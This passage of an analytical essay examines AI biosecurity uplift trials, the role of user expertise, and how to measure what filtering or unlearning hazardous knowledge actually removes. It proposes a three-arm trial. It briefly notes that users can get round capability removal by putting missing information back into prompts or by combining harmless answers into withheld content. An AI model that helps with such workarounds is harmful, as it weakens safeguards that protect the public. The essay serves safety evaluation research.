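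Both sides rely on one large trial of models that are now well out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials every six months, and adds that nobody yet knows whether they overestimate or underestimate the effect of models outside a trial. Participants in the Active Site trial had a fully equipped laboratory, which would make success easier than in real life, but they had to stop after eight weeks and could not study at home.

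### What the user brings

Models seem to help people more if they can judge the answers. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 performed at a level that matched the user's own expertise. According to Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1, this can happen because users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward. Biologists also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though these gains could have been due to chance.

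However, several experts who tested Mythos Preview thought that it helped most where they knew least. One of them cautioned that this impression might only reflect how hard it is to notice mistakes outside one's own field.

A harmless exercise shows more clearly how far a model can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled in using models and asked them to design a way to protect a crop from disease. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included a specialist in plant disease. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. All the general biologists had doctorates, so the model was filling a gap between neighbouring fields, which is much smaller than the gap a novice faces.

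The user's contribution matters even more when a capability has been removed from the model. Filtered models can use information missing from their training data if someone puts it in the prompt, but the user must first find it and recognise that it is relevant. A novice may never do this, but a biologist from a neighbouring field might, and would also be better at spotting the model's mistakes. Trials with novices could therefore find that removal works well even if it works less well against people with related expertise.

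People can also combine several harmless answers into one the developer meant to withhold, so a trial has to measure what participants achieve rather than whether any single reply was hazardous.

### The trial that nobody has published

In all of these trials, people used models that still had their hazardous knowledge. No published trial has given people a filtered or unlearned model, so uplift from retained knowledge alone has not been measured. Researchers who remove capabilities test the model rather than people using it. For example, *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into removable parts of a model and then deletes those parts. The paper evaluates the removal with multiple-choice questions, which can't show what a person could do with the remaining knowledge.

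Let *s* be the share of people who succeed under each condition. The uplift from a complete model then has two parts:

$$s_{\text{complete}} - s_{\text{internet}} = (s_{\text{complete}} - s_{\text{filtered}}) + (s_{\text{filtered}} - s_{\text{internet}}).$$

The first part is the uplift that removal takes away, and the second is what remains. Existing trials estimate only the total. In the baking example, the total is 10 points. Suppose a developer had removed everything about sourdough from the model and kept general cookery and chemistry. Removal would have eliminated nearly all of the uplift if 21 percent of people succeeded with that model, but hardly any if 29 percent did. The trial with the complete model would give the same result in both cases.

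The null result with a complete model does not settle whether a filtered model could help novices. A model with less knowledge should not help more than a complete one, but the Active Site interval extends to 2.62 times, so the complete model's effect could still be substantial. Later models have also improved at ordinary biology, which filtering leaves in place.

A filtered model could also change how people work in ways that are hard to predict. It may direct users to the right papers if its answers flag gaps in its knowledge. But confident, false answers could leave users worse off than if they had only the internet, making the second part of the uplift negative. The wrong choices in the Active Site trial show how much bad advice can hinder users.

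To measure the two parts, researchers would need to randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a complete model or a filtered one. The two models should differ only in the removed knowledge. The models that O'Brien and colleagues released meet this condition, but they are too small and too poor at following instructions to help a novice, so a failure would be weak evidence about stronger models. Researchers should also let participants give documents to the model, and should recruit people with some expertise as well as novices.

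Such a trial would need about 290 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 20 and 30 percent success, and about 1,250 per group to detect a difference between 25 and 30 percent. A trial that large is hard to imagine in a biology laboratory, but the subject does not have to be dangerous. Researchers could remove knowledge of a harmless craft from a model, then ask people to learn the craft with that model's help. The result would be a better guide to dangerous biology if the craft also depended on scarce written knowledge and manual skill.
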